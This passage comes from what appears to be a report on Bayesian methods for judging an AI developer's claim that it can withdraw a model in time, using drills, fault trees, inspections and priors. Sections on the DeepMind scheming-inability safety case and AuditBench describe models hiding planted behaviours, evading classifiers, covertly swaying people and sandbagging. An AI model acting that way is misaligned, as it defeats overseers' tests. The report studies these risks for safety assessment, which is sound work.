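To turn each SPAR-H prediction into a prior, Groth and colleagues used the distribution Beta(0.5, b) and chose b so that its average, 0.5/(0.5 + b), matched the prediction. For a prediction of 0.167, b is about 2.5. That prior has the weight of three earlier demands with half a failure among them. They then added the simulator results by the beta-binomial rule:

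| Emergency | SPAR-H prediction | Crews that failed | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss of feedwater | 0.001 | 0 of 4 | 0.00099 |
| Complex tube rupture, without a time limit | 0.167 | 1 of 4 | 0.214 |
| Complex tube rupture, with a 40-minute limit | 0.167 | 3 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Loss of cooling and seal water | 1 | 4 of 4 | about 1 |
| Basic tube rupture | 0.0001 | 0 of 3 | 0.0001 |

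The complex tube rupture has two rows because the study used two definitions of failure. Under the first, crews had to isolate a damaged steam generator and control the pressure before a relief valve opened, and one of the four crews failed. The second added a 40-minute limit set by the experimenters, and three of the four failed. The same four runs therefore give an error rate of about one in five under the first definition and one in two under the second. The estimate rose under both definitions, and the researchers concluded that SPAR-H had underestimated the risk.

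For the basic tube rupture, matching the prediction of 0.0001 produced Beta(0.5, 4999.5), a prior with the weight of 5,000 demands. All three crews passed, which hardly changed the estimate. Even if one had failed, the estimate would have risen only to 0.0003. Setting the prior this way gives it more weight the rarer the predicted error is, regardless of how well anyone has tested the prediction. Groth and colleagues warn that such a prior is hard to update with sparse data on rare events, and they suggest comparing it with others.

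They also argue that the runs made SPAR-H more credible wherever the results agreed with its predictions. This overstates the support for the basic tube rupture prediction, because crews with a true error rate of 0.1, a thousand times the predicted rate, would still pass three runs in a row 73% of the time.

Hindsight may also have improved the agreement. The researchers rated the conditions for each run using a Halden report that also gave the outcomes. For the loss of cooling and seal water, which all four crews failed to handle, they rated the available time "inadequate", and SPAR-H automatically sets the error rate to 1 at that rating. The correct prediction would be stronger evidence for SPAR-H if they had rated the time before the runs.

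The same method, applied to the withdrawal tree's 0.07, gives a prior with the weight of about seven demands. One failed drill would raise the average from 0.07 to 0.18, and one passed drill would lower it to 0.06. This prior is light enough for drills to correct, but only because the predicted failure is fairly common.

The method also depends on simulator crews behaving like crews in a real accident. Groth and colleagues accept that simulated accidents may be harder than real ones, but argue that this does not matter as long as people respond the same way to the same conditions. Their argument holds only if the eight conditions cover everything that affects performance, and those conditions do not include, for instance, a crew's knowledge that no real reactor is at stake.

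### Model discrepancy

A model can be wrong even when all its inputs are right. Kennedy and O'Hagan called the remaining difference between the model's output and the real process "model inadequacy", and statisticians now mostly call it model discrepancy. They gave it a term of its own in the equation that connects a model to data:

observation = model output at its best settings + discrepancy + measurement error

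Many analysts leave out the discrepancy and calibrate the model, adjusting its settings until it fits the data. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) explains that this forces the model to fit even when its structure is wrong, and often produces biased settings.

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) demonstrates the problem with an imaginary machine that converts effort into work. In the model, work equals effort times a fixed efficiency. The true efficiency is 0.65, but the model omits friction, so the real machine falls further short of the model's prediction as effort increases.

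O'Hagan fits the model to observations with efforts between 0.1 and 4. Eleven observations give an estimated efficiency of 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029, which is three standard deviations from the true value. Ninety-one observations give 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, which is more than six standard deviations from the true value. With unlimited data, the estimate would settle at 0.565 with no uncertainty. The extra data reduce the random error but don't correct for the friction missing from the model, so the analyst becomes increasingly certain of a wrong value. The fitted model is also wrong outside the observed range. At an effort of 6, it predicts about 3.4 units of work, but the machine delivers 3.0.

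Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) added a discrepancy term to this model, using a Gaussian process, which describes an unknown curve while assuming little beyond smoothness. Predictions within the observed range became accurate. The estimate of efficiency became much less certain, which was an improvement, but it still missed the true value of 0.65. The data could not separate the efficiency from the discrepancy, because for any efficiency there is some discrepancy curve that makes the fit perfect. They recovered the true value only by including realistic prior knowledge of the discrepancy, in this case that no work is lost to friction at zero effort and that the loss grows with effort.

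*Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) also notes that the method can give unreasonable settings yet predicts the physical response more reliably, and provides some theoretical support for those predictions. *Shrinkage-Constrained Functional Calibration for Complex Computer Models* (Myhill, Martinez and Russcher, 2026) describes a method that keeps each setting close to a best estimate, lets it vary with the conditions, and uses the discrepancy term to cover whatever mismatch remains. This reduces the confusion between settings and discrepancy, but someone still has to supply good estimates and decide how closely to hold the settings to them.

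The withdrawal developer would have the same problem if it tuned its simulation to past drills. Suppose drills run slowly because people hesitate to take down a popular product, and the simulation leaves this hesitation out. The developer can still make the simulation fit the drills by lengthening another step, such as the script's running time. The simulation may then predict office-hours drills well but a holiday outage badly, because an empty office would affect the hesitation and the script differently. A main reason for building the model was to predict conditions that drills seldom cover. The developer also cannot tune the simulation to a drill and then count that drill again as fresh evidence about X.

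The fault tree also needs an allowance for discrepancy. If the developer treated the tree's figure of 0.07 as exact, it would be 100% confident that X is at most 0.1. Suppose instead that it thinks there is about a two in three chance that the true odds of failure are within a factor of two of those implied by the tree. X then probably lies between 0.036 and 0.13, and if the error in the log odds is normally distributed, the developer is 71% confident that X is at most 0.1. If it also expects such trees to be optimistic because they omit some faults, so that the true odds are typically one and a half times the predicted odds, its confidence falls to 49%.

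The factor of two has to come from outside the tree. The best source would be a record comparing earlier predictions for similar procedures with how often those procedures failed, but few developers can have such a record yet. When there are only a few observations to compare with a model, the *Discussion* of the subject in the documentation for mogp-emulator, a statistical software package, uses expert judgement of the discrepancy. This is reasonable if the developer states the judgement openly, so that a reviewer who thinks a factor of three is more realistic can recalculate and get 64% instead of 71%.

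### Testing the model against drills

Passes and failures are a weak test of a model when drills are few. If the tree is right about X, the probability of four clean drills in a row is 75%. If X is 0.2, it is still 41%. A clean year therefore favours the tree's estimate over this much higher value by a likelihood ratio of only 1.8.

Timings can reveal an error much sooner. Suppose the order reaches someone with authority within ten minutes in 99% of simulated withdrawals, but takes 25 minutes in the first real drill. The drill may still finish inside the hour and count as a pass, but the developer has good reason to doubt that part of the model. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* suggests checking a model against several outputs, or under several operating conditions, to distinguish wrong settings from discrepancy. Each drill can provide a time for every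 step and for every data centre, if someone records them.

Jackson and colleagues suggest further checks for their cyber-risk networks that suit a withdrawal model equally well. Experts can look for missing variables, and analysts can compare the output with other measures of the same risk and check whether the model would have predicted new incidents. For this last check, the developer should write down its predicted times before each drill, since a prediction adjusted afterwards will nearly always fit. It will also learn more from drills under new conditions, such as at night or with one cloud partner out of action, than from repeating a drill under the same conditions.

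## Turning inspection findings into numbers

The fault tree gives a 3% chance that the engineer's credentials are missing or expired when a withdrawal order arrives. An inspector can check the credentials today, so the developer can learn more without waiting for a drill. If the inspector finds no problem, the 3% estimate should fall by an amount that depends on how often the inspector would notice missing or expired credentials.

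### What an inspection can show

Inspections work best for faults that are clearly present or absent at the time. A full duty roster does not show whether the person on call will wake up when paged, or will agree to take down a popular product without first consulting the chief executive.

In their study of cyber misuse, Barrett and colleagues include the claim that a developer will take its AI system offline within a day of the safety claim becoming false. The evidence is a successful test of the emergency protocol, but they raise the doubt that staff may not follow it under pressure. They note that judging the shutdown claim requires forecasting whether executives would really accept the cost of a shutdown. If a successful test leaves doubt about whether people would follow the protocol, reading the protocol will not remove that doubt.

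Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, advise assessors to separate a claim about something measured from a claim about something useful. Their example is a count of bullet holes in American bombers during the Second World War, which covered only aircraft that had survived. These had 1.73 holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that planes hit in the engines had not come back, so it would have been a mistake to infer from the count that the fuselage needed armour. An inspector who checks only the accounts on the official list makes a similar mistake if the accounts most likely to fail are not on it.

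### The clean-inspection formula

Let f be the probability of the fault before the inspection, and let d be the detection probability, the chance that the inspector finds the fault if it is there. Assume for now that the inspector never reports a fault that does not exist. A clean result can then come about in two ways. Either the fault is absent, which has probability 1 − f, or it is present and the inspector misses it, which has probability f(1 − d). These add up to 1 − fd, and the missed fault's share of the total is its new probability:

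probability of the fault after a clean inspection = f(1 − d)/(1 − fd)

For the credentials, f is 0.03. If the inspector would find a bad credential 70% of the time, a clean inspection lowers that probability to 0.03 × 0.3/(1 − 0.021), or about 0.009. With the probabilities of the other two faults unchanged, the tree's total becomes 1 − 0.98 × 0.978 × 0.991, so the prediction for X falls from 0.07 to about 0.05. If the developer still trusts the tree's odds to within a factor of two, its confidence that X is at most 0.1 rises from 71% to 86%.

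Those figures hold only on the day of the inspection, because passwords expire and people change jobs. The claim, however, covers orders that arrive at any time. If the probability of a bad credential rises steadily back to 0.03 by the next quarterly inspection, it averages about 0.02 over the quarter. This brings the tree's average total to about 0.06 and the confidence to 78%. Checking the credentials every morning would preserve most of the gain.

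If the inspector finds a bad credential, the developer can replace it. The developer should also find out why nobody had noticed, since other credentials may have lapsed for the same reason and the 3% estimate may have been too low. Real inspectors also raise false alarms. If this one wrongly reports a fault in 2% of sound cases, a reported fault is real only 52% of the time, so it should be checked again before anyone revises the tree. False alarms at this rate barely change what a clean result means.

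### Entering the finding at the part inspected

The formula applies only to the credential fault, because d describes how well the inspector finds bad credentials. Pages that nobody answers and servers that the script misses are separate faults, which alone make 4.2% of withdrawals late. Even a perfect inspection of the credentials cannot bring the tree's total below that. Applying the formula to the whole procedure, with f = 0.07 and d = 0.7, gives 0.022, less than half the correct figure.

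Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the problem with playing cards. Learning that a card is an ace makes it more likely to be the ace of hearts, which is red, but is no evidence that the card is red. Similarly, finding that the credentials work makes it more likely that the whole withdrawal procedure is in order, but is no evidence that the duty manager will answer.

The earlier calculation with two hypotheses was simplified by giving a clean inspection a likelihood ratio of 2 for the whole procedure. To justify that ratio, the developer would have to estimate how often weak procedures of every kind pass inspection, which is much harder than estimating how often an inspector spots an expired password.

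The developer should not count inspections or simulated withdrawals as drills in the beta-binomial rule. If an inspection reveals something that affects several parts, such as careless handovers between shifts, the developer can give that shared cause its own node in a Bayesian network.

### Estimating the detection probability

The most direct way to estimate d is to plant faults and count how many the inspector finds. Suppose a colleague secretly disables ten test credentials and the inspector finds seven. Starting from Beta(1, 1), the beta-binomial rule gives Beta(8, 4) for d, with an average of 0.67 and a 90% range from 0.44 to 0.87. For a single clean inspection, the formula uses only the average, and the probability of a bad credential is 0.010 instead of 0.009. The range matters when the same person inspects repeatedly, because someone who overlooks a fault once may overlook it every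 time.

Planted faults give a fair estimate only if they are about as hard to find as real ones. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in 56 language models. Each model had one of 14 behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was further trained not to disclose it when asked directly. An automated investigator's success in auditing the models varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and better adversarial training made the audits harder still. An estimate of d from the easier models would be too high for the harder ones.

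The withdrawal developer has the same problem on a small scale. A deleted account is easier to spot than one that logs in normally and lacks only the permission to stop a server. The developer should plant both kinds of fault in roughly the proportions seen in real faults, or estimate d separately for each.

Another way to estimate d is to have two people inspect the same items without comparing notes. Suppose an internal auditor finds 12 faults among several hundred credentials and an outside contractor finds 10, with 8 in common. The auditor caught 8 of the 10 faults the contractor found, which suggests a d of 0.8 for the auditor, and the contractor caught 8 of the auditor's 12, which suggests a d of 0.67 for the contractor. Both estimates are too high if the two inspectors tend to overlook the same sort of fault.

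The developer can also record faults discovered after a clean inspection, whether in drills, real orders or everyday work. If inspections found 14 faults over two years and another 6 were discovered later, d is about 14/20, or 0.7. The developer needs logs that show whether each of the six already existed when the inspector looked. The estimate is still likely to be too high, because some missed faults will not have been discovered yet.

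If d remains unknown, the developer can at least see how much it matters:

| Detection probability d | Chance of bad credentials after a clean inspection | Tree's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 0.021 | 0.062 |
| 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.056 |
| 0.7 | 0.009 | 0.050 |
| 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.042 |

A cautious developer would use the lowest value of d it can defend. If it cannot defend any value, it should set d to zero and leave the 3% unchanged. The inspection is still worth doing because it may find something to repair.

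### Confirmation measures

After a clean inspection, an assessor may be very confident that the credentials are in order only because they were very confident beforehand. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed confirmation measures for how much the evidence itself contributes, and in particular how strongly it favours a claim over its denial. In the table, C is the claim that the credentials are in order, E is the clean inspection with d = 0.7, and logarithms are to base 10.

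| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Keynes | log of P(C given E) / P(C) | 0.009 |
| Good | log of P(E given C) / P(E given not C) | 0.52 |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim | [P(E given C) − P(E given not C)] / [P(E given C) + P(E given not C)] | 0.54 |

Keynes's measure is near zero because the developer was already 97% sure of the claim, so its confidence had little room to rise. Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. That ratio is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and doesn't depend on what the developer believed beforehand.

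Researchers disagree somewhat about which measure is best. Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Bayes' factor* for the likelihood ratio as the measure of evidence in court. In *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure*, Roche describes an argument by the philosopher José Zalabardo that it is the only adequate measure of four leading candidates. Bloomfield and Rushby see value in using several measures, because each makes assessors consider a different question. The developer needs the likelihood ratio to update X.

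The other measures can still help expose a weak judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby let experts answer in words, with "neutral" standing for a probability of 0.5 and "confident" for 0.9. Moving from neutral to confident scores 0.26 on Keynes's measure, a result Bloomfield and Rushby call rather lukewarm. The same change scores 0.95 on Good's measure, because the odds rise from 1 to 9. A score therefore means little unless the assessor names the measure. Barrett and colleagues also point out that Bloomfield and Rushby set no threshold for a sufficient score.

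Asking how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false is useful even without numbers. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives the example of a tool that checks whether software has passed its tests. Engineers had validated the tool extensively, but on the previous version of the system, and the requirements had since changed slightly. The paper concludes that, without knowing more about the tool, the old validation provides no evidence that it works for the changed requirements, because the validation results would be the same whether or not the tool handled those requirements correctly. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a method for the separate problem of carrying confidence from individual findings through a whole argument.

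### The external review of DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* applied confirmation theory to tests of a real AI model. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the work for three months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

DeepMind argued that an AI model needs both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming. It used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have what it would need. Such tests resemble an inspection in which the fault is a dangerous ability, and d is the chance that the tests would reveal the ability if the model had it.

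The reviewers considered whether the tasks represented the ability, whether the model had clearly done badly on them, and whether it would also fail in deployment. They found that most of the support for DeepMind's claim came from two stealth tests, in which the model had to cover its tracks or get prohibited content past a classifier. Failure on a third test, of long-term strategic rule-breaking, could equally have come from poor planning. The remaining two gave weak evidence against the claim. In one, current models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

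Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests required the model to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model might also fail them because it lacked persistence or skill with tools. As with stealth, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show the behaviour tested, and weak support for the claim that it lacked the ability that would matter in deployment.

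As an invented example, suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that the model had the dangerous ability. If the tests would reveal the ability 80% of the time when it is present, the model's failing them lowers that chance to about 2%. If they would reveal it only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 7%. Tests might miss the ability because of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The reviewers found no argument in DeepMind's case for ruling this out.

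Even perfect tests would have settled only the part of the argument they addressed. The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and in 2012 a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Both incidents required only access to a critical system and a failure of ordinary controls, with no stealth involved.

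The two reviewers who weighed the evidence valued the exercise because it made them examine the tests from different angles, but found that its outputs "were not directly useful". This makes sense because a rating of "weak" cannot be multiplied by prior odds. A rough range for d, even a wide one, would have let readers calculate how far the tests should change their minds.

Later in 2026, Barrett and colleagues considered whether the fictional RobotCorp could rely on DeepMind's argument for its coding agent. They repeated the finding that the proxy tasks only weakly confirmed the stronger claims, but they did not reassess the tests, so their paper adds no independent support for it. They also called DeepMind's case unsound, partly because DeepMind and the reviewers had raised doubts that remained unresolved. They planned to remove the argument from RobotCorp's safety case and rely on controls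 over the agent instead. They expect that arguments from inability will probably stop being viable for the most advanced systems as AI models become more capable.

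## Choosing the prior

Before the developer can update on its drills, it has to express what it already knows about the withdrawal procedure as a probability distribution for X. Most reasonable distributions would lead to much the same result after thousands of drills, but when there are only a few, the choice can determine the result. After six passed drills in a row, the developer could apply Bayes' theorem correctly and report either 52% or 93% confidence that X is at most 0.1, depending on the distribution it started with.

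### Uniform and Jeffreys priors

Analysts who want to keep opinion out of the calculation often start from a standard "uninformative" prior. The simplest is the even prior used so far, Beta(1, 1), also called the uniform prior. With it, analysts don't have to defend anyone's judgement, and they get almost the same results as the frequentist test counts.

A uniform prior is still a definite belief, and a pessimistic one. A developer who adopts it accepts a 90% probability that its procedure fails on more than one order in ten, and a 50% probability that it fails on more than half. Fullwood, Erdmann and colleagues (1977) pointed out that using "no prior information" amounts to assuming a mean failure probability of 50%, which they thought hardly appropriate for a reactor's emergency shutdown system.

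Whether a prior is even also depends on the scale. The uniform prior puts 90% of its weight between 0.1 and 1 but only 0.9% between 0.001 and 0.01, so an engineer who thinks in powers of ten would not call it even. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys devised a rule that gives the same prior whichever scale the analyst uses. For a failure probability, the rule produces Beta(0.5, 0.5), which Idaho National Laboratory lists as the non-informative choice in its reliability software documentation.

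The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0 and 1, with a 20% probability that X is at most 0.1 and another 20% that X is at least 0.9. It suits a measure that probably works either nearly always or hardly ever, such as a shutdown command that engineers may have wired to the wrong servers. A few passes make low values of X very unlikely, so confidence in the measure rises quickly.

The Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), is still more extreme and concentrates all its weight at 0 and 1. Zio (2026) explains in lecture notes that it yields a valid posterior only when the data include at least one failure and one success. A developer who has run six drills without a failure therefore cannot use it.

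These differences shrink as data accumulate. Zhao and colleagues calculated how far a self-driving fleet with 43 deaths would have to drive to support a given bound on its fatality rate. The uniform prior required 6.40 billion miles and the Jeffreys prior 6.33 billion. After only six clean drills, however, the same two priors give the withdrawal developer 52% and 75%.

### A prior fitted to the model's prediction

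The fault tree predicts that X is about 0.05 once an inspector has found the credentials in order. Groth and colleagues' rule for turning a predicted error rate into a prior gives Beta(0.5, 9.5), which has a mean of 0.05. With this prior, the developer starts out 84% confident in its claim, close to the 86% it obtained earlier by trusting the tree's odds to within a factor of two.

Such a prior uses knowledge of this specific procedure, and a reviewer can trace it to the faults and probabilities in the tree. The Jeffreys prior would become Beta(0.5, 9.5) after nine passed drills, so the developer is treating the tree as equivalent to nine passes that nobody has observed, or more than two years of drilling. The developer needs to justify those nine passes, like the factor of two, from outside the tree.

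### Priors from similar systems

Nuclear engineers can often draw on the records of many similar machines. Course slides from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, use Beta(0.957, 190) as the prior for the probability that equipment fails to start, based on past failure rates at US commercial plants. This prior has an average of 0.5% and carries as much weight as about 191 attempted starts. Six tests without a failure would barely change the average, but one failure in six would double it to about 1%.

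No comparable record of AI model withdrawals exists. If several other companies shared their drill results, and their rates of late withdrawal averaged 10% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the developer could use the beta distribution with that average and spread, Beta(0.8, 7.2), as its prior. This would give it 63% confidence before its own first drill. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes, and an early report for the NRC examined it for components that seldom fail. If the companies' rates were all close to 10%, the prior would be much narrower and the developer's own drills would change its estimate less.

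The developer must also argue that its procedure is comparable to the others. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, think this is hard to show for software, because control systems that look alike may do quite different jobs in different industries. They also warn that even an assessor who is certain that new software is more reliable than the old will get overly optimistic predictions if they use the old system's distribution as the prior. One alternative after a change is a mixture prior that gives only part of its weight to the old record.

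Public results for AI systems are far more plentiful than withdrawal records, and Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used them to set a prior in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*. They entered a competition in which programs predict how often an AI system will succeed on an unfamiliar benchmark after seeing at most 31 of its results. Their program set the average of a beta prior from 17.7 million public responses and gave the prior a fixed weight of two observations. Its error score was 24.6% lower than that of a program that always predicts 50%.

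The public responses contributed little to this success. When the researchers replayed 79 pairings of system and benchmark, the fitted averages scored 0.2003, where lower is better. A fixed average of 0.5, which at this weight is the uniform prior, scored 0.1996. Giving the fitted averages the weight of 32 observations worsened the score to 0.2288. The improvement came from letting new results quickly outweigh the prior. One reason the public responses helped so little is that 46 of the 79 pairings had no usable history for the particular AI model and fell back on a general average.

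That result is a reason to give little weight to priors drawn from a broad mixture of AI evaluations. It matters less for the withdrawal claim, because the competition rewarded good predictions of ordinary successes and failures and did not test confidence in a bound on a fairly rare failure.

### Expert judgement

When records are missing, the prior usually comes from engineers' judgment. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, doubt that this works well for critical software. They argue that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and horse-racing bookmakers do. Software experts see comparatively few products and seldom learn the true failure probability of the reliable ones.

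A structured procedure can stop the most senior person from setting the prior, though it cannot supply the missing experience. The developer can question each engineer separately, ask for reasons along with figures, and include some questions whose answers it already knows, to find out who is overconfident. It should also ask about things people can picture, such as how many of the next 20 drills they expect to run late, because few engineers have an opinion about the parameters of a beta distribution.

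Suppose one engineer thinks X is as likely to be above 5% as below it and gives a 10% chance that it exceeds 16%. Beta(1, 13.5) fits those answers and implies 76% confidence in the claim. A colleague who has seen more night shifts puts the median at 12%, and Beta(1, 5.4) implies 43%. Giving each distribution half the weight loses less information than persuading the two to agree on a compromise, and it gives the developer a starting confidence of 60%. Six clean drills raise this to 80%, partly because the weights shift to 59% for the first engineer and 41% for the colleague, since the first engineer had thought such a run more likely.

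The textbook chapter *Prior Distributions* recommends checking a fitted prior by looking at what it predicts. In its example, a survey of 20 students about texting while driving, the chosen prior gives an 83% chance that at most four will admit to it. Anyone who thinks that figure is wrong should adjust the prior. The same check can be applied to the uniform prior, which gives only a 14% chance that six drills in a row will pass. If everyone at the company would be astonished by a failure, the uniform prior does not represent their beliefs, even if the report uses it.

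### Conservative Bayesian inference

These methods all produce a complete curve, but the evidence usually supports only one or two points on it. Littlewood and colleagues contrast the statement that X has exactly a Beta(1, 1000) distribution with the statement that X is below 1 in 1,000 with at least 80% probability. The second is far easier to defend. Conservative Bayesian inference, the method behind the earlier road-vehicle figures, needs only a statement of the second kind and gives the lowest confidence consistent with it.

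Suppose the developer can justify 70% confidence that X is at most 0.01, and nothing more. It then passes n drills. The least favourable prior places the 70% and the remaining 30% at the values of X that make the posterior result worst.

The 70% prior probability can be spread in any way over failure probabilities from 0 to 0.01. A procedure with failure probability X passes all n drills with probability (1 − X)^n, so a run of drills without failures makes low values of X more probable. To give the developer as little benefit as possible, the prior puts all of the 70% at 0.01, the worst value allowed.

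The doubtful 30% can lie anywhere above 0.01, but the most cautious prior puts all of it just above 0.1, where the claim is false but a clean run is as likely as it can be. Anything between 0.01 and 0.1 would count towards the claim. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a prior that looks pessimistic can lead to optimistic conclusions. If the 30% were put at 1, for example, where the procedure always fails, a single passed drill would rule it out and leave the developer certain that its claim was true.

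After n passes, the confidence is therefore at least

0.7 × 0.99^n / (0.7 × 0.99^n + 0.3 × 0.9^n)

For six passes this is 0.659/(0.659 + 0.159), or 81%. We can use odds to find how many passes the developer needs for 90% confidence, which is odds of 9 to 1. The odds start at 7 to 3 and each pass multiplies them by 0.99/0.9 = 1.1, so n passes are enough if 1.1^n is at least 27/7, or about 3.86. Fourteen passes give 3.80 and fifteen give 4.18, so the developer needs 15.

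The number of passes needed depends heavily on the partial belief. With 50% confidence that X ≤ 0.01 instead of 70%, the developer would need 24 passes, more than the 22 required by the frequentist calculation. With 70% confidence that X ≤ 0.05, it would need 25. If it could justify only 86% confidence that X ≤ 0.1, no number of passes would be enough, because the least favourable prior would put 86% of the probability at exactly 0.1 and the rest just above, and the developer could not distinguish the two from drill results.

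The 70% also needs a justification. The fault tree does not provide one, since its prediction is five times higher than 0.01. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be as good as intended, and then reducing the figure somewhat in case the records are flawed.

Compliance with a standard is a weaker basis for a prior. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that X is at most 1 in 1,000, partly because the developers had to meet the corresponding level of IEC 61508. Littlewood and colleagues use a similar example but decline to endorse the reasoning. Strigini and Povyakalo reject it because nobody has shown scientifically that a given set of precautions keeps the failure probability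 below a given figure.

### Six drills under each prior

| Prior | Confidence before any drill | After six passes | After five passes and one failure | Clean drills needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 10% | 52% | 15% | 21 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 20% | 75% | 25% | 13 |
| Fault tree, Beta(0.5, 9.5) | 84% | 93% | 62% | 4 |
| Other companies, Beta(0.8, 7.2) | 63% | 82% | 45% | 12 |
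| Two engineers, equal weights | 60% | 80% | 44% | 13 |
| Conservative, 70% belief that X ≤ 0.01 | 70% | 81% | 0% | 15 |

Only the fault-tree prior meets the developer's 90% target after six passes. It starts at 84% before the first drill, and the drills raise it to 93%. Since most of the final figure comes from the fault tree, a reviewer who doubts it should concentrate on checking the tree.

Under the uniform and Jeffreys priors, the drills supply nearly all the information, but the two results still differ by 23 points. Both priors start with an average failure probability of 50%, so neither is a neutral standard for judging the other priors.

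The zero in the bottom row is correct, and it has the same cause as the car formula's sensitivity to a single death. The developer did not rule out a procedure that never fails, so after one failure the least favourable prior is the one that puts the whole 70% at X = 0, a value the failure rules out. If the developer could show that every such procedure fails at a rate of at least 1 in 1,000 orders, its confidence would rise only to 3%.

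This sensitivity can persist even with more data. In the car example with 43 deaths, the conservative method required 78.9 billion miles, about twelve times as many as the uniform and Jeffreys priors. Zhao and colleagues defend the gap on grounds of public safety. But the two-part belief works better for records without failures than for records with some. An assessor who has watched a system fail 43 times would probably no longer take seriously a prior that allowed for an almost perfect car.

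### Are the worst-case priors too pessimistic?

Zhao and colleagues argue that a complete prior adds assumptions the assessor never meant to make, and that with few or no failures the result will be very sensitive to them. A conservative calculation avoids arguments about the shape of the prior, because if the least favourable prior consistent with the stated belief meets the target, all the others do too. The thesis *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* adds that regulators can still treat a result too pessimistic to use as a warning about claims that rest on looser reasoning.

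The objection is that nobody believes the worst-case prior. Under that prior, the withdrawal developer would have to believe that X is either exactly 0.01 or just above 0.1. Some of the method's developers share this discomfort. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, call it generally unreasonable to put a lump of probability on one particular non-zero value. They propose that assessors remove the priors they find unbelievable from the allowable set before seeing the test results.

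In one of their examples, an assessor is 50% sure that a program will never fail and gives a 5% chance that it fails more than once in 1,000 demands. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the worst-case belief that it will never fail rises only to 52.6%. This is because the worst-case prior puts the remaining 45% probability on failure rates just above zero, which no test can distinguish from zero.

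They then restricted the non-zero part of the prior to beta distributions, which have no lumps. This raised the figure to just 52.7%. When they also excluded U-shaped curves, which pile up at both ends, it rose to 84%. Almost all of the gain therefore came from excluding U-shapes, which is a further belief about X and has to be justified separately.

Pruning the withdrawal developer's priors in the same way would be a serious mistake. The flattest-topped curve of this family with 70% of its weight below 0.01 is about Beta(1, 120), which implies more than 99.99% confidence that X ≤ 0.1 before anyone has held a drill. The curve's thin tail is an assumption that settles the question, even though the curve is smooth and looks reasonable.

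A safer way to reduce the pessimism is to justify one more point on the prior distribution. If the developer could defend 85% confidence that X ≤ 0.1 as well as 70% that X ≤ 0.01, only 15% of the least favourable prior would lie above the 0.1 bound. Six passes, rather than fifteen, would then be enough for 90% confidence that X ≤ 0.1.

Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, points out that when a conservative result misses its target, the assessor cannot tell from the result whether the system is not good enough or the calculation is too harsh. He also found that assumptions chosen for caution can become optimistic once failures appear. He studied systems with two channels, either of which can shut a plant down. The usual cautious assumption is that if the simpler channel has any fault, it fails whenever the other does. Under this assumption,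 if the other channel fails alone, the simpler one must be faultless, so the assessor becomes certain that the system will never fail.

For the withdrawal developer, the conservative figure is most useful as a lower bound. A result of 90% would strongly support the claim. The actual result of 81% shows only that six drills and a 70% belief are not enough by themselves, so the developer needs more evidence or a better-founded prior.

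### Belief in a fault-free system

An assessor may have better grounds for believing that a simple piece of software has no relevant faults than for believing that it fails once in 100,000 demands. Simplicity and proof are evidence of correctness, whereas a failure rate of that size seems to imply that faults exist. The belief that software is fault-free also applies however long the software is in service. In an example from Strigini and Povyakalo, a system will face 10,000 demands, and an assessor wants to be 90% sure that it survives them all. The assessor can show either that X is at most 1 in 100,000 or that the software has a 90% probability of being fault-free.

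The conservative method combines test results with a prior that puts some probability on a failure rate of zero, the fault-free case, and the rest on whichever failure rate makes the forecast most pessimistic. Suppose an assessor gives a 50% probability to fault-freeness and a car fleet then runs for a year without a failure. The chance of a second failure-free year is above 80% even in the worst case. If the assessor starts at 90%, the chance is above 95%. For longer forecasts, the worst-case chance of no failures falls towards the assessor's initial probability of fault-freeness.

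Evidence for that original belief is hard to collect, because nobody can know that an earlier product was fault-free, only that it ran for a long time without failing. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore move the lump of prior probability from a failure probability of zero to a very small one. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*, base the belief on operating experience with similar earlier systems.

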